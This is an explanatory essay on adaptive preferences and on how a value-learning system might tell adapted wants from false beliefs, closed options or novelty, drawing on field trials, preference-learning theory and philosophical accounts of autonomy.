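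Among men who didn't hear the figure, 23 per cent chose the service, and hearing it raised the share by 9 percentage points. The increase came from the men who had underestimated support, whose sign-up rate rose by more than half. Men who hadn't underestimated it were unaffected. This is evidence that the corrected belief made the difference, since encouragement from the researchers would probably have influenced both groups. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. The trial was too small to detect a change in how many wives had such jobs.

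In a second experiment, a survey company let about 300 women choose between making calls from home for a day and interviewing people in malls for 20 per cent more pay. Before choosing, a random group heard that 82 per cent of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. In that group, 33 per cent chose the mall and 26 per cent turned up there, compared with 18 and 15 per cent of the other women.

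Both jobs were open to every woman, so this is an information test and not an option-set test. Many who chose to work from home did so partly because of a belief about how other people would react, and their choice changed when someone corrected it. Other people's reactions are a possible drawback of the mall job, so the change doesn't show that the women came to like the work itself any better. The result for the men is more ambiguous, because the researchers didn't ask them again for their own opinions, and hearing the figure may have persuaded some who had been opposed.

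Giving people information doesn't always help, and how they receive it can matter more. Lowe and McKelway (2025) gave either the husband or the wife a ticket that let the wife enrol in a weaving job. The other spouse heard nothing about the ticket, received information about it, or received the information and discussed it with their partner. Experts had predicted that both information and discussion would raise enrolment. Information alone had no effect on enrolment, while adding discussion halved it. If the study had tested information only in combination with discussion, the result would have looked like evidence that informed couples don't want the job.

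People also lack information about options they could try at any time. A strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of 5 and 6 February 2014. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to see what commuters did afterwards. They looked at 6,946 people who had made the same morning journey on each of the ten working days before the strike. Those who travelled differently during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be making a different journey on 14 February, more than a week after the strike ended.

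Commuters were not randomly assigned to travel differently, and people who like to experiment may be more willing both to find a way round a strike and to change their route later. When the researchers instead compared people whose usual stations had closed with those whose stations had stayed open, the gap was 2.6 points. That comparison depends less on the commuters' own choices, but it misses people who had to change route because a connecting station had closed.

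Every alternative route was already open before the strike, so the study is evidence about information and habit, not about the feasible set. The lasting changes tended to be larger around stations where the Underground map distorts distances most, which suggests that people had lacked information. Larcom and colleagues calculate that the commuters' earlier reluctance to experiment would have been sensible only if trying one new route for a day cost them more than £380, and they conclude that people experiment too little. A villager who has never taken a job that was open to her may also have experimented too little.

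### A job that opened and closed

The trial by Hsu and colleagues in refugee camps in Bangladesh comes closest to opening an option, closing it and asking people again. Refugees there have very little chance of paid work. In 80 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, the researchers selected couples and used a lottery to give either the husband or the wife a six-week job recording neighbours' daily activities. The job paid 300 taka (about three dollars) a day, four days a week.

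Fifteen months after it ended, the researchers unexpectedly offered each couple one week's work for one spouse. They asked husband and wife separately who should take it. To measure how strong each preference was, they then raised the proposed wage for the spouse who wasn't chosen until the person answering no longer minded who worked.

| | Husband had worked | Wife had worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
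| Wives who wanted the new job themselves | about 64% | about 83% |
| Husbands who wanted their wife to have it | about 25% | about 51% |

On average, a husband who had done the earlier job would give up the new one only if his wife earned 63 per cent more than he would. If his wife had done the earlier job, he was nearly indifferent.

These differences lasted more than a year after the job closed, so they didn't depend on the job still being available. Couples may have thought that whoever did the work last time should do it again, but Hsu and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because views about women's work in general had also changed. For example, husbands of women who had worked were 10 percentage points more likely to say that women's work had no costs. They seem to have learned this from seeing their wives work without the trouble that others expected.

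Two features of the design limit what it can show about adaptation. The researchers made the surprise offer only to couples in which somebody had worked, so the gap combines the effect of the wife having worked with that of the husband having worked. They also asked about preferences when a job was on offer again, so they would have missed a wish that faded while there was no work and returned with the offer. To detect it, they would have had to ask the same question shortly before making the offer.

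### Ratings before and after a choice

Even a well-designed trial can mislead if researchers sort people by what they chose. Psychologists studying whether choices change preferences had this problem for decades. In the *free-choice* experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. Psychologists traditionally took this to mean that people come to like what they chose and dislike what they gave up, much as the fox does.

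In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern appears when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a person's true liking for any snack is either 4 or 6, with equal probability. Each rating she gives is one point too high or one point too low, also with equal probability. She rates two snacks 5. Each could be a 4 she rated too high or a 6 she rated too low, so there are four equally likely cases. She picks the snack she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally.

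| True liking for the two snacks | Liking for the chosen one | Liking for the rejected one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The errors in the second round of ratings average zero, so the chosen snack's rating rises from 5 to 5.5 and the rejected one's falls from 5 to 4.5. Her liking for each snack stayed the same, but her choice gave the researchers information that was missing from her first ratings.

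Chen and Risen's remedy was a control in which people rate the items twice before choosing. In the example, the second ratings would again average 5.5 and 4.5 when sorted by the later choice, even though people hadn't chosen yet when they gave them. Any real effect of choosing equals the gap in the original order minus the gap in the control.

Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017), in *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, used this control with snack foods and hungry volunteers. One group rated how much they liked each snack. Another group said how much of their four Australian dollars they would pay for each one, knowing they might have to buy some of the snacks in an auction afterwards. The table shows the average change between the two rounds for pairs that people had valued about equally.

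| Measure and item | Choice between the two rounds | Choice after both rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking (1 to 8), chosen | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Liking (1 to 8), rejected | −0.34 | −0.41 |
| Bid (dollars), chosen | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Bid (dollars), rejected | −0.26 | −0.03 |

With liking ratings, the gap between chosen and rejected snacks was no larger when the choice came first, so the artefact can account for the whole gap. With bids, choosing widened the gap by about 39 cents, on an average bid of $1.78. The liking ratings were also much noisier, and noise produces the artefact. People's first and second ratings correlated at only 0.13, compared with 0.87 for the bids.

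In the second experiment, separate groups bid only on snacks they could buy or only on snacks they couldn't. The effect on bids reappeared for snacks people could buy, though it was smaller, and it wasn't reliable for the others. None of the experiments with bids found an effect when people already clearly preferred one snack. A third experiment again found no effect on liking ratings.

Later work also suggests that a real effect remains. In *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, Vinckier and colleagues (2019) compared statistical models of how people decide whether to make a physical effort for food. Models in which people's actions change how they later value things fit the data better. Enisman and colleagues (2021) pooled studies with corrected designs in a meta-analysis and found that choosing does change preferences.

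The villager's case differs because the volunteers devalued snacks they had turned down, and she never had the chance to turn the job down. The snack result still matters for analyzing a village trial. Suppose researchers select villagers who rate home and town equally, open the job, and find that those who took it now rate town higher. They would expect that result even if the job had changed nobody's mind. Comparing everyone who was offered the job with everyone who wasn't avoids mistaking this result for an effect of the job. To study the people who took the job, the researchers need a group who gave both ratings before the job opened.

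### Letting the learner pick the circumstances

A lottery gives everyone the same chance of an offer, but a learner could also work out which new situation would tell it most. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for doing this. The learner repeats five steps:

1. List reward functions that fit what the person has done so far, weighted by how probable each one is.
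2. For each environment it could set up, find the plan that would do best on average across those reward functions.
3. Calculate how much that plan would lose, on average, compared with a plan made by someone who knew the true reward.
4. Set up the environment where this loss is largest, and watch what the person does there.
5. Update the probabilities and start again.

In symbols, the learner chooses the environment T that solves

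max_T min_π E_R[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

Here π is a plan, R is a reward function drawn from the learner's current beliefs, V is the value of a plan, and V* is the value of the best plan for that reward.

For the villager, we assume that the learner assigns equal probability to her preferring home and her preferring town, and that the employer would agree to vary the pay.

| Circumstances | Best for her if she favours home | Best for her if she favours town | Expected loss from the learner's best plan |
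| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job closed | Home | Home | 0 |
| Job open, pays 8 | Home | Home | 0 |
| Job open, pays 11 | Home | Town | 0.5 |
| Job open, pays 13 | Home | Town | 1 |
| Job open, pays 18 | Town | Town | 0 |

The method would open the job at a wage of 13. At that wage, one kind of villager prefers home by 2 and the other prefers town by 2, so any single plan has an even chance of losing 2. A wage of 18 would bring both kinds to town, so the learner could infer little from a villager's move about which kind they were.

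The researchers first tried this in a small maze with three goal squares and some lava. A simulated expert always heads for the nearest goal, so watching it repeatedly in one maze reveals only that goal. The learner moved the obstacles and found all three goals and most of the lava after seeing the expert in three mazes. Three mazes with random obstacles weren't enough, and some random layouts left the expert no way through.

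The researchers then used an approximate version for a continuous maze and three simulated robots. They gave each learner 50 demonstrations and tested its inferred rewards in new environments. A score of 100 matches the expert, and a score of 0 is no better than acting at random.

| Task | Environments chosen by the method | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
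| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Seeing several environments helped in nearly every case. Choosing them carefully helped further in the continuous maze and Swimmer, but in the other two, random choice did about as well. In Swimmer, two methods that only imitated the expert scored above 100, better than all of these. The later method by Villin and colleagues, described in the section on forecasting, adds guarantees about how well the inferred reward will transfer.

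Both methods assume that the person has the same reward function in every environment, so neither can represent someone who stops wanting a job when it is closed to them and wants it again when it opens. To allow for adaptation, the learner would have to let the villager's reward depend on which options are open. It could then set up the earlier comparison between weaving and the stall, once with the job closed and once with it open.

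### What a trial can't offer, and what it can cost

No trial on the villager herself can answer the always-open question. The closest trial would open the job in some villages, chosen by lottery, and compare the women who grow up there with women in the other villages. That would take ten or twenty years, and the results would be about the next generation. Some options, such as having a child or leaving the country for good, are too permanent to offer on trial.

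Even when researchers can make the offer, a short trial can miss slow changes. Suppose a bonus gets the villager to travel every day, and her cost of travel falls steadily from 5 to 3 over a year. If the bonus ended after six weeks, she would stay at home with probability 0.85, only slightly below the 0.88 of the first morning. If it ended after a full year, the probability would be 0.50. Researchers who ran the six-week trial would probably conclude that she simply prefers home.

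If a villager's choice depends on who else goes, researchers can run the lottery among villages instead of individuals, but they then need many villages.

Returning people to the old situation is the hardest stage to justify, because it means taking the job away. By then the villager may have lost the buyer for her piecework or taken on a debt against her new wages. Hsu and colleagues told participants at the start that the work would last six weeks, and found no sign that households were worse off when they surveyed them again a few weeks after it ended. That is reassuring about short jobs with a known end, but less so about jobs that people have built their lives around. Researchers can avoid taking jobs away by opening them in some villages a year before others and comparing the villages during that year. They can also study jobs that were going to end anyway, such as seasonal work.

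Even the group that only hears about the pay may suffer. If the villager stopped wanting the job because wanting it hurt, telling her that it pays 13 may make her want it again even though the employer still won't hire her.

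## Ruling out other explanations of a changed preference

Suppose the villager works at home for years, says home is better, and takes the town job when it opens. Adaptation would explain this, but so would several other things, and each would lead a value learner to infer something different about what she wants.

- *Adapted ranking.* She came to rank home above town because the job was closed, and the opening undid this. Her years of contentment are a poor guide to what she wants now, and her new choice is a better one.
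- *Closed option.* She preferred town all along and couldn't have it. Her wants never changed, her days at home show nothing about them, and her praise of home was a way of speaking well of what she had.
- *False belief.* She thought the job paid 8 and heard the true pay on the day it opened. Her wants are the same as before. Her two choices put her travel cost between 1 and 6 in units of pay.
- *Learning by trying.* She went on the first day out of curiosity and found that the work suited her. Her first trip shows little about her wants, but her decision to stay shows more.
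- *Switching cost.* The buyer of her piecework used to drop anyone who left, and agreed to hold her place when the employer started hiring. She may have favoured town for years, but by too little to risk losing her buyer.
- *Novelty or the tester.* The job was new, or she thought the researchers hoped she would go. The learner should infer very little.

Novelty can have a large effect for a short time. If she favours home by 2, and novelty adds 3 to the value of town, she goes to town with probability 0.73 in the first week. Once the novelty wears off, the probability falls to 0.12.

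| Explanation | Evidence that separates it from the others |
| --- | --- |
| Adapted ranking | She once wanted the job, stopped wanting it after the employer stopped hiring from her village, and wanted it again when hiring resumed |
| Closed option | While the job was closed, she kept applying or told a friend that she would go if she could |
| False belief | Her ranking changes when she hears the pay, with the job still closed |
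| Learning by trying | Her ranking changes after some weeks at work, not on the first morning, and lasts after the job closes |
| Switching cost | Women with access to the job move as soon as the buyer agrees to hold their places |
| Novelty | She goes less often after a few weeks, and she also accepts other new offers that are no better than what she has |
| The tester's expectations | She goes less often when the employer makes the offer with no researcher involved |

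The employer can easily spoil this evidence by changing several things on the same day, such as by opening the job the same morning the buyer agrees to hold her place.

An adapted ranking and a closed option are the hardest to tell apart, which is why Elster and Baber can disagree about the same cases. On either account she goes on the first morning, and may well praise home again if the job closes. The accounts differ over what she wanted *while* it was closed, so the evidence has to date from then. For example, the employer could sell places on a waiting list for half a day's pay. A woman who wants the job might buy one, and a woman who has stopped wanting it would not. (Neither would a woman who wants the job but thinks the list is hopeless.)

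But selling the places could change what she wants. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports two studies in which people adjusted how desirable they judged a future event to be, even though they weren't responsible for the outcome. If the villager wants the job again as soon as she hears of a waiting list, she will look like someone who had wanted it all along.

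Rationalisation can look like learning by trying. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) models people who adapt their goals, attitudes or beliefs to justify choices they have already made, and predicts that sunk costs (money or effort that nobody can get back) affect later choices. If the villager has bought a season's bus pass, she may decide that she likes the work because the pass would otherwise be wasted. The employer could test this by refunding the price to half the women, chosen by lottery after they have paid, and letting everyone keep the pass. If the women with refunds leave sooner, some of what looked like learning was probably rationalisation.

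### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

Each row of the table relies on an assumption about people, such as that novelty fades or that people apply for jobs they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't avoid such assumptions, however much behaviour it observes.

They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. The learner sees only her behaviour. Suppose the villager's behaviour consists of two rules: when the job is closed, she says that home is better, and when it is open, she goes to town. At least five pairs of planner and reward function produce exactly this behaviour.

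| What she wants | How she acts on her wants | What a system serving those wants would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Town more than home | Takes the best option she can get, and praises whatever she has | Keep the job open |
| Home more than town | Can't resist a new offer | Keep new offers away from her |
| Nothing | Follows the two rules regardless | Anything at all |
| To follow the two rules | Always does what she wants most | Help her keep following them |
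| To break the two rules | Always does what she wants least | Stop her from following them |

The general proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and follows the two rules. The pair fits her behaviour, so her behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Longer observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. A trial that opened and closed the job ten times would only add to the planner's list of rules.

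The learner's ignorance can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the learner does, some reward function it can't rule out would make it lose at least half as much as the worst possible action would. Suppose the villager favours either home or town by 2 and the learner has no idea which. Choosing for her could lose 2. The best the learner can do is toss a coin, which loses 1 on average in either case.

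Preferring simple explanations resolves this kind of difficulty in many learning problems, but it doesn't rule out the last three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. Any pair that fits must generate the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The last three pairs add only a line or two to that program, so they are about as simple as an explanation that fits can be.

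The sensible pairs also have mirror images. For the villager who wants town more than home, we can reverse her reward function so that she wants home more, and have her planner reverse it back before acting. The reversals add almost nothing to the program's length. A learner that prefers short programs therefore can't distinguish a woman who wants town from one who wants home but always chooses the opposite of what she wants.

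Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that the explanations people find reasonable are longer than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of someone's biases has to include how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of the villager would also have to include how much she exaggerates the merits of what she has, and whether she exaggerates more about work than about food.

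One can object that program length depends on the programming language, and that some language gives the reasonable account the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their result to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. I don't think the objection helps a learner much, because someone would already have to know the right account to design a language that favoured it.

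### Assumptions about how people plan

People regularly infer each other's wants and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others probably want and what counts as acting sensibly, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. They suggest looking for a small set of these assumptions and learning the rest from data.

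In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that attributes the student's mistakes to random noise can't tell whether he underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. A learner that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. For example, if it assumes he overvalues short-term rewards, it may infer that he enjoys writing through the night and delete the paper so that he can do it again.

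They first assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. This rules out many strange planners but not the mirror images, since someone could pursue the opposite of what she wants in every task. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- The person is close to optimal, so the learner starts from a planner that acts well and adjusts it to fit the behaviour.
- The learner knows what the person wants in *some* tasks. It uses those tasks to learn how she plans, then holds the planner fixed and finds the wants that best explain her behaviour elsewhere.

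In simulated navigation tasks, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But to learn it, Shah and colleagues had to replace an exact planning calculation with a neural network that approximated one, and the approximation errors were much larger than the gain.

In the villager's case, known wants would still help to check whether novelty attracts her. Everyone can agree that she would rather sell her cloth for a higher price. A new buyer could offer slightly less than her present one and have no other advantage. If she sells to him for the first week anyway, she is someone who tries new things, and the learner should discount her first week in town. This assumes that she treats new buyers and new jobs alike. Shah and colleagues call their own version of that assumption strong, since people may have different biases in different tasks.

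More recent work asks which assumptions are enough for a particular kind of data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison between two chatbot answers as a small experiment, in which the question and answers are the treatment and the person's choice is the outcome. A learner can infer what people would choose from pairs they haven't seen if three conditions hold:

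- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when given that pair.
- *No confounding*: nothing unrecorded affects both which pairs a person sees and which answers she prefers.
- *Positivity*: every pair has some chance of coming up.

Under the two-option form of the Boltzmann rule, these conditions also identify the difference in reward between two answers, but not the reward of either one. The rule is an assumption about the planner, so this result doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's.

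Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show how the conditions fail when users write their own questions. Medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. If the data doesn't record who is an expert, a learner may wrongly predict that everyone likes jargon on those topics. Recording expertise solves the problem only if experts and non-experts both see all kinds of answer. Predicting choices about new texts also requires describing texts by features such as topic and tone, and collecting data in which those features vary separately.

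The villager's record violates positivity, because a job that is closed to her has no chance of being offered. If the employer hires mainly in villages where people already want the work, comparing villages introduces confounding. A lottery would fix both problems. Adaptation causes another, because the framework assigns each person one answer to each pair of options, while the villager's answer to "home or town?" may depend on what was open to her last year. A learner could treat her past options as part of the treatment, but it would then need data on people like her with each possible set of past options.

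### A change of belief or a change of desire

Even if the learner knows that the villager always chooses what she expects to be best, it still has to work out how much of her choice comes from what she believes and how much from what she wants. Hill (2007) compares three formal models of adapted preferences in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*. He focuses on how decisions in different situations relate to one another, and argues that the difficulties arise once there are several decisions and situations to explain.

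The fable illustrates why several situations matter. La Fontaine's fox has a false belief about the grapes, Elster's has stopped wanting them, and Baber's still wants them but sees no point in yearning. All three walk away from the vine. Other situations would separate them:

| Situation | Thinks these grapes are sour | Has stopped wanting grapes | Still wants them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bunch from this vine falls at his feet | Leaves it | Leaves it | Eats it |
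| A ripe bunch from another vine falls at his feet | Eats it | Leaves it | Eats it |
| A friend who loves ripe grapes asks if this vine is worth a ladder | Says no | Says yes | Says yes |

The label determines how a value learner should use the villager's earlier choices. If her belief changed, those choices are still good evidence about her wants once the learner allows for the mistake. If her wants changed, they are evidence about wants she no longer has.

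Some economists have denied that wants change at all. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) examines the economist Gary Becker's view that fixed tastes, the same for everyone, are enough to explain behaviour. It compares a model in which only a person's information changes, one in which her prior beliefs can also change, and one in which her fundamental desires can change too. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that some fundamental preferences do change. A learner that uses only the first model will never find an adapted desire, because it will attribute every change in what a person seems to want to new information.

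Observing more situations would distinguish the foxes in the table, but only if what the fox wants doesn't depend on the facts he is uncertain about. When it does, beliefs and utilities can trade off. Let p(s) be the probability that a person gives to state s of the world, and u(a, s) the utility of option a in that state. Her expected utility for a is

Σ p(s) u(a, s) = Σ q(s) × [p(s) u(a, s) / q(s)], with the sums running over every state s.

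Here q can be any other probability distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. The term in square brackets is a new utility function. A person with beliefs q and this utility function assigns every option the same expected utility as the original person does, so she makes the same choices from any set of options.

In the villager's case, suppose that the road to town floods in wet years, and consider two accounts of her:

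| | Chance of a wet year | Town, dry year | Town, wet year | Home, dry year | Home, wet year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She expects floods often | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Her family needs her in floods | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

On both accounts, town has an expected utility of 5 and home 3.2, so she takes the job. Bets wouldn't distinguish the accounts either. A prize that is worth 1 to her in any year on the first account is worth 2.5 in a wet year on the second, so a bet on a wet year is worth 0.5 on both.

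The result of the information test, however, depends on which account is right. Suppose rainfall records show that seven years in ten are wet, and the learner replaces her belief with 0.7. Her informed choice is then town on the first account, where town is worth 3.8 and home 3.2, but home on the second, where town is worth 5 and home 6.2. The learner can't tell from her past choices which account is right.

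It could instead assume that a day at home is worth the same to her every year, which rules out the second account, or it could ask her how often she expects floods. The first remedy assumes something about her wants, and the second relies on her words as well as her choices. Hill cites several economists, including Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, who have studied when choices can determine a person's probabilities.

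Finding out a fact can also change how someone values the options. Krishna and Sadowski (2020), in *Information Dependent Utilities and Beliefs*, model people whose utilities depend on both the information they choose to get and its content. If the villager starts asking about wages, she may also start to care more about money. A learner that assumes her utilities are fixed would attribute the whole change in her preference to her new belief about pay.

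### Reporting a range of answers

The learner can't avoid making assumptions, so it should state them and check how much each one affects its answer. Molinari describes two ways of doing this. A researcher can start with the data alone, find every answer that fits, and add assumptions one at a time, reporting how much each narrows the range. Or she can start with a full model that gives a single answer and relax the assumptions she trusts least, which economists call *sensitivity analysis*.

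For the verdict that the villager's ranking was adapted, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Which way it pushes the verdict | How to vary it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her wants stay the same when options open or close | Rules adaptation out | Let her utilities depend on whether the job is open |
| Women in her position usually adapt | Towards adaptation | Halve and double the prior odds |
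| She meant it when she said that home was better | Towards adaptation and away from a closed option | Vary how many women who want the job would say the same |
| She knew the pay | Towards adaptation and away from a false belief | Try the figures she might have heard |
| Novelty fades within weeks | Towards adaptation, if she stays longer than that | Allow six months |
| Women in another village differ from her only in their access to the job | Makes any other difference between the villages look like adaptation | Use several comparison villages |
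| A new option leaves the relative odds of the old ones unchanged | Makes a shift between weaving and the stall look like a changed ranking | Let similar options compete more closely |

To see how much these can matter, suppose the evidence leaves three explanations: an adapted ranking, a closed option, and novelty. The learner starts by giving them equal weight. A woman who has adapted, or who really favours home, would certainly say that home is better. A woman who wanted town all along might say so too, but the probability is unknown, so the learner tries both 10 and 90 per cent. It also tries halving and doubling the weight on adaptation.

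| Evidence | Probability that she had adapted, equal weights | After also varying the weight on adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She praised home while the job was closed and went to town on the first day | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| She was also going to town on a day six months later | 0.50 to 0.82 | 0.33 to 0.90 |

Her choice on the later day makes novelty an unlikely explanation, because a woman who really prefers home would by then go to work with probability only 0.12. But it doesn't help distinguish an adapted ranking from a closed option, so the range stays wide however long she keeps the job. An old job application letter would help much more, if she wrote it while she was telling everyone that home was better.

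A forecast of what she would choose needs the same treatment. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, study the distribution a modeller assumes for things they can't observe, such as a person's daily moods. Economists often pick this distribution because it makes the calculation easy, but it affects both the utilities they estimate from choices and the new choice they then calculate. The forecast may also depend on rare moods that the data contain little evidence of.

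Christensen and Connault consider every distribution within a set statistical distance of the usual one. Among those that fit the data and the rest of the model, they find the smallest and largest forecasts. Repeating this with greater distances shows how quickly the range widens. Under certain conditions, the range eventually becomes the one that the model and data allow with no assumption about the distribution. Checking only tiny changes to the distribution is easier, but it can miss that a forecast is much more sensitive in one direction than the other.

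Suppose a villager can work at home or, on some days, take a job in town. When the job is open and pays 13, she values working at home 2 units of utility more than the job, and she works at home on 88 per cent of such days. How often would she work at home if the job paid 15? The extra pay is worth 1 unit to her, so her preference for home would shrink to 1 unit. Suppose also that the learner knows these utilities from other evidence and is unsure only about her moods, which each day add something to the value of home or of town.

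| What the learner assumes about her moods | Probability that she works at home |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond the 88 per cent | 0 to 0.88 |
| They favour town as often as home | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Small moods are also more common than large ones | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| They follow the distribution behind the Boltzmann rule | 0.73 |

The upper limit is 0.88 because better pay in town can't make her stay at home more often. The 0.73 figure depends on the exact distribution, but we need only assume that her moods favour neither place to forecast that she would stay at home at least half the time. If the learner also had to estimate the utilities from her choices, the ranges could be wider.

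## What a learner should do with the result

Suppose the villager relies on a learner to find her work, and the town employer has just started hiring from her village. She says that home is better, but the learner's tests suggest that she might prefer town if she had a real chance of it. The learner could:

- ignore the result and keep finding her piecework
- give her stated preference less weight
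- act on the preference it predicts, by ending her piecework and signing her up for the town job
- arrange a month's trial in town that lets her return to her piecework, and watch what she does
- ask her what she would choose

The learner could ignore a correct result and keep serving a preference that comes from resignation, or it could act on a wrong result and move her out of a settled way of life. Suppose the first mistake is a loss of 2 for her and the second a loss of 6, because she would also lose her buyer and the daily life she has built around working at home. A trial is a loss of 0.4 in trouble and missed earnings, and for now we assume that it always shows which place she prefers.

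| Response | Loss if she would prefer home | Loss if she would prefer town | Average loss at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the result | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Move her to town | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Arrange a trial | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask, and move her only if she says she would go | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 |

(The last row reuses the earlier assumption that 90 per cent of women who favour home would say they would stay, and so would 70 per cent of those who would take a real offer.)

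Moving her is better than ignoring the result only if the learner is more than 75 per cent sure that she would prefer town. The trial is better than both if the learner is between 20 and 93 per cent sure. Asking her what she would choose is no better here than ignoring the result, because so many women who would take the job say they wouldn't. Other questions are more useful, such as whether she would like a trial and who else in her family would have a say. She can also refuse the trial, a possibility the table leaves out.

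Giving her preference less weight can hide how much the choice matters. If the learner averages a lead of 2 for home with a lead of 2 for town, it gets zero, as if where she works hardly mattered. But one of the two places is better by 2, and it is uncertain which. The average would give the learner no reason to give up 0.4 for a trial, so it should keep the two possibilities separate.

The discussion so far concerns the opened-today question. If her preference fails only the always-open version, moving her would be a mistake. She now dreads the road, and sending her down it would add to the harm of the exclusion. The learner could look for someone to walk with her. She may also have a complaint against the employer, even if she is now content at home.

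If the job is still closed, the learner can't arrange a trial. Its report can still do harm, because an employer who hears that the village women prefer home has an excuse not to hire them. The learner should report that she "prefers home with town closed", without shortening this to "prefers home".

### Whether adaptation matters in itself

Dale Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that adaptation explains nothing that a sound theory of well-being doesn't already explain. For example, if the villager prefers to stay home because she is wrong about the pay, the problem is her false belief, which would be just as much of a problem if the job had always been open. If piecework is ruining her eyesight, it is bad for her on any theory that counts health as part of a good life, whatever the history of her preference. But if she knows the pay, is in good health, and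 would stay home even if the job opened, it is hard to say why satisfying her preference would be bad for her, even if it came from years of exclusion.

Philosophers who, like Colburn, see adaptation as a failure of autonomy can answer that she had no say in how the exclusion shaped her life. *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo 2016) gives an account of autonomy that sets requirements for the options a person has, but not for which one she prefers. On this account, two women could both prefer home, and only the one who had decent alternatives would do so autonomously.

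A learner often doesn't need to settle whether adaptation matters in itself, because either way it is a reason to doubt that the villager's praise of home predicts what she would do if the job were open to her. The answer does matter for the healthy, informed woman who would stay home anyway. If only her well-being counts, the learner has nothing left to fix, but if autonomy counts too, she still lacks an option she ought to have, and the learner might press the employer to open the job to her even though she wouldn't take it.

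Another option is for the learner to question a preference only if the person had no real alternatives and what she prefers is incompatible with a basic level of well-being. It would then leave most contented villagers' preferences unquestioned.

### The risk of disrespect

Tests for adaptation are used mostly on people who have had few options, so most of the people they misjudge are also from this group. Suppose 30 of the 100 women in a village have adapted, and a test flags 80 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others. It will flag 24 women correctly and 14 wrongly. If a learner stopped believing any woman who was flagged, it would dismiss 14 women whose preference for home had nothing to do with the closed job, while still believing better-off people in town.

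The philosopher Serene Khader addresses this danger in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a 2011 book about development work with poor women. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she denies that people with adapted preferences are irrational or lack autonomy, and sees them as making reasonable choices within narrow limits. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing and formed in conditions that don't support it. We must also believe that the person might change the preference after examining it and experiencing better conditions, which is close to an option-set test.

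Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and a value learner could make each of them:

- They treat a choice among bad options as an overall preference, like the learner that wrongly assumed the town job was open.
- They miss a trade-off that someone has imposed. In Khader's example, a woman risks HIV infection because refusing would anger her husband. A learner might infer that she cares little about her health, when she is protecting her income and physical safety.
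- They mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

Khader's main safeguard is deliberation. The outsiders start with an intentionally vague idea of flourishing, and work out with the person what it means in her life and what should change. If her choice is reasonable given her options, they should try to improve the options and leave her preferences alone. This advice favours the trial over moving her. But Khader also warns that more income or choice doesn't always empower people, since a woman's earnings may provoke violence at home. The learner should therefore talk to the villager before arranging even a trial.

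The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from claims about how to treat people. It may be disrespectful to tell someone that her preferences aren't autonomous, but that doesn't show that they are. The objection seems right, but it weakens the safeguard only slightly, because a learner can offer the villager a trial without deciding whether her preferences are autonomous.

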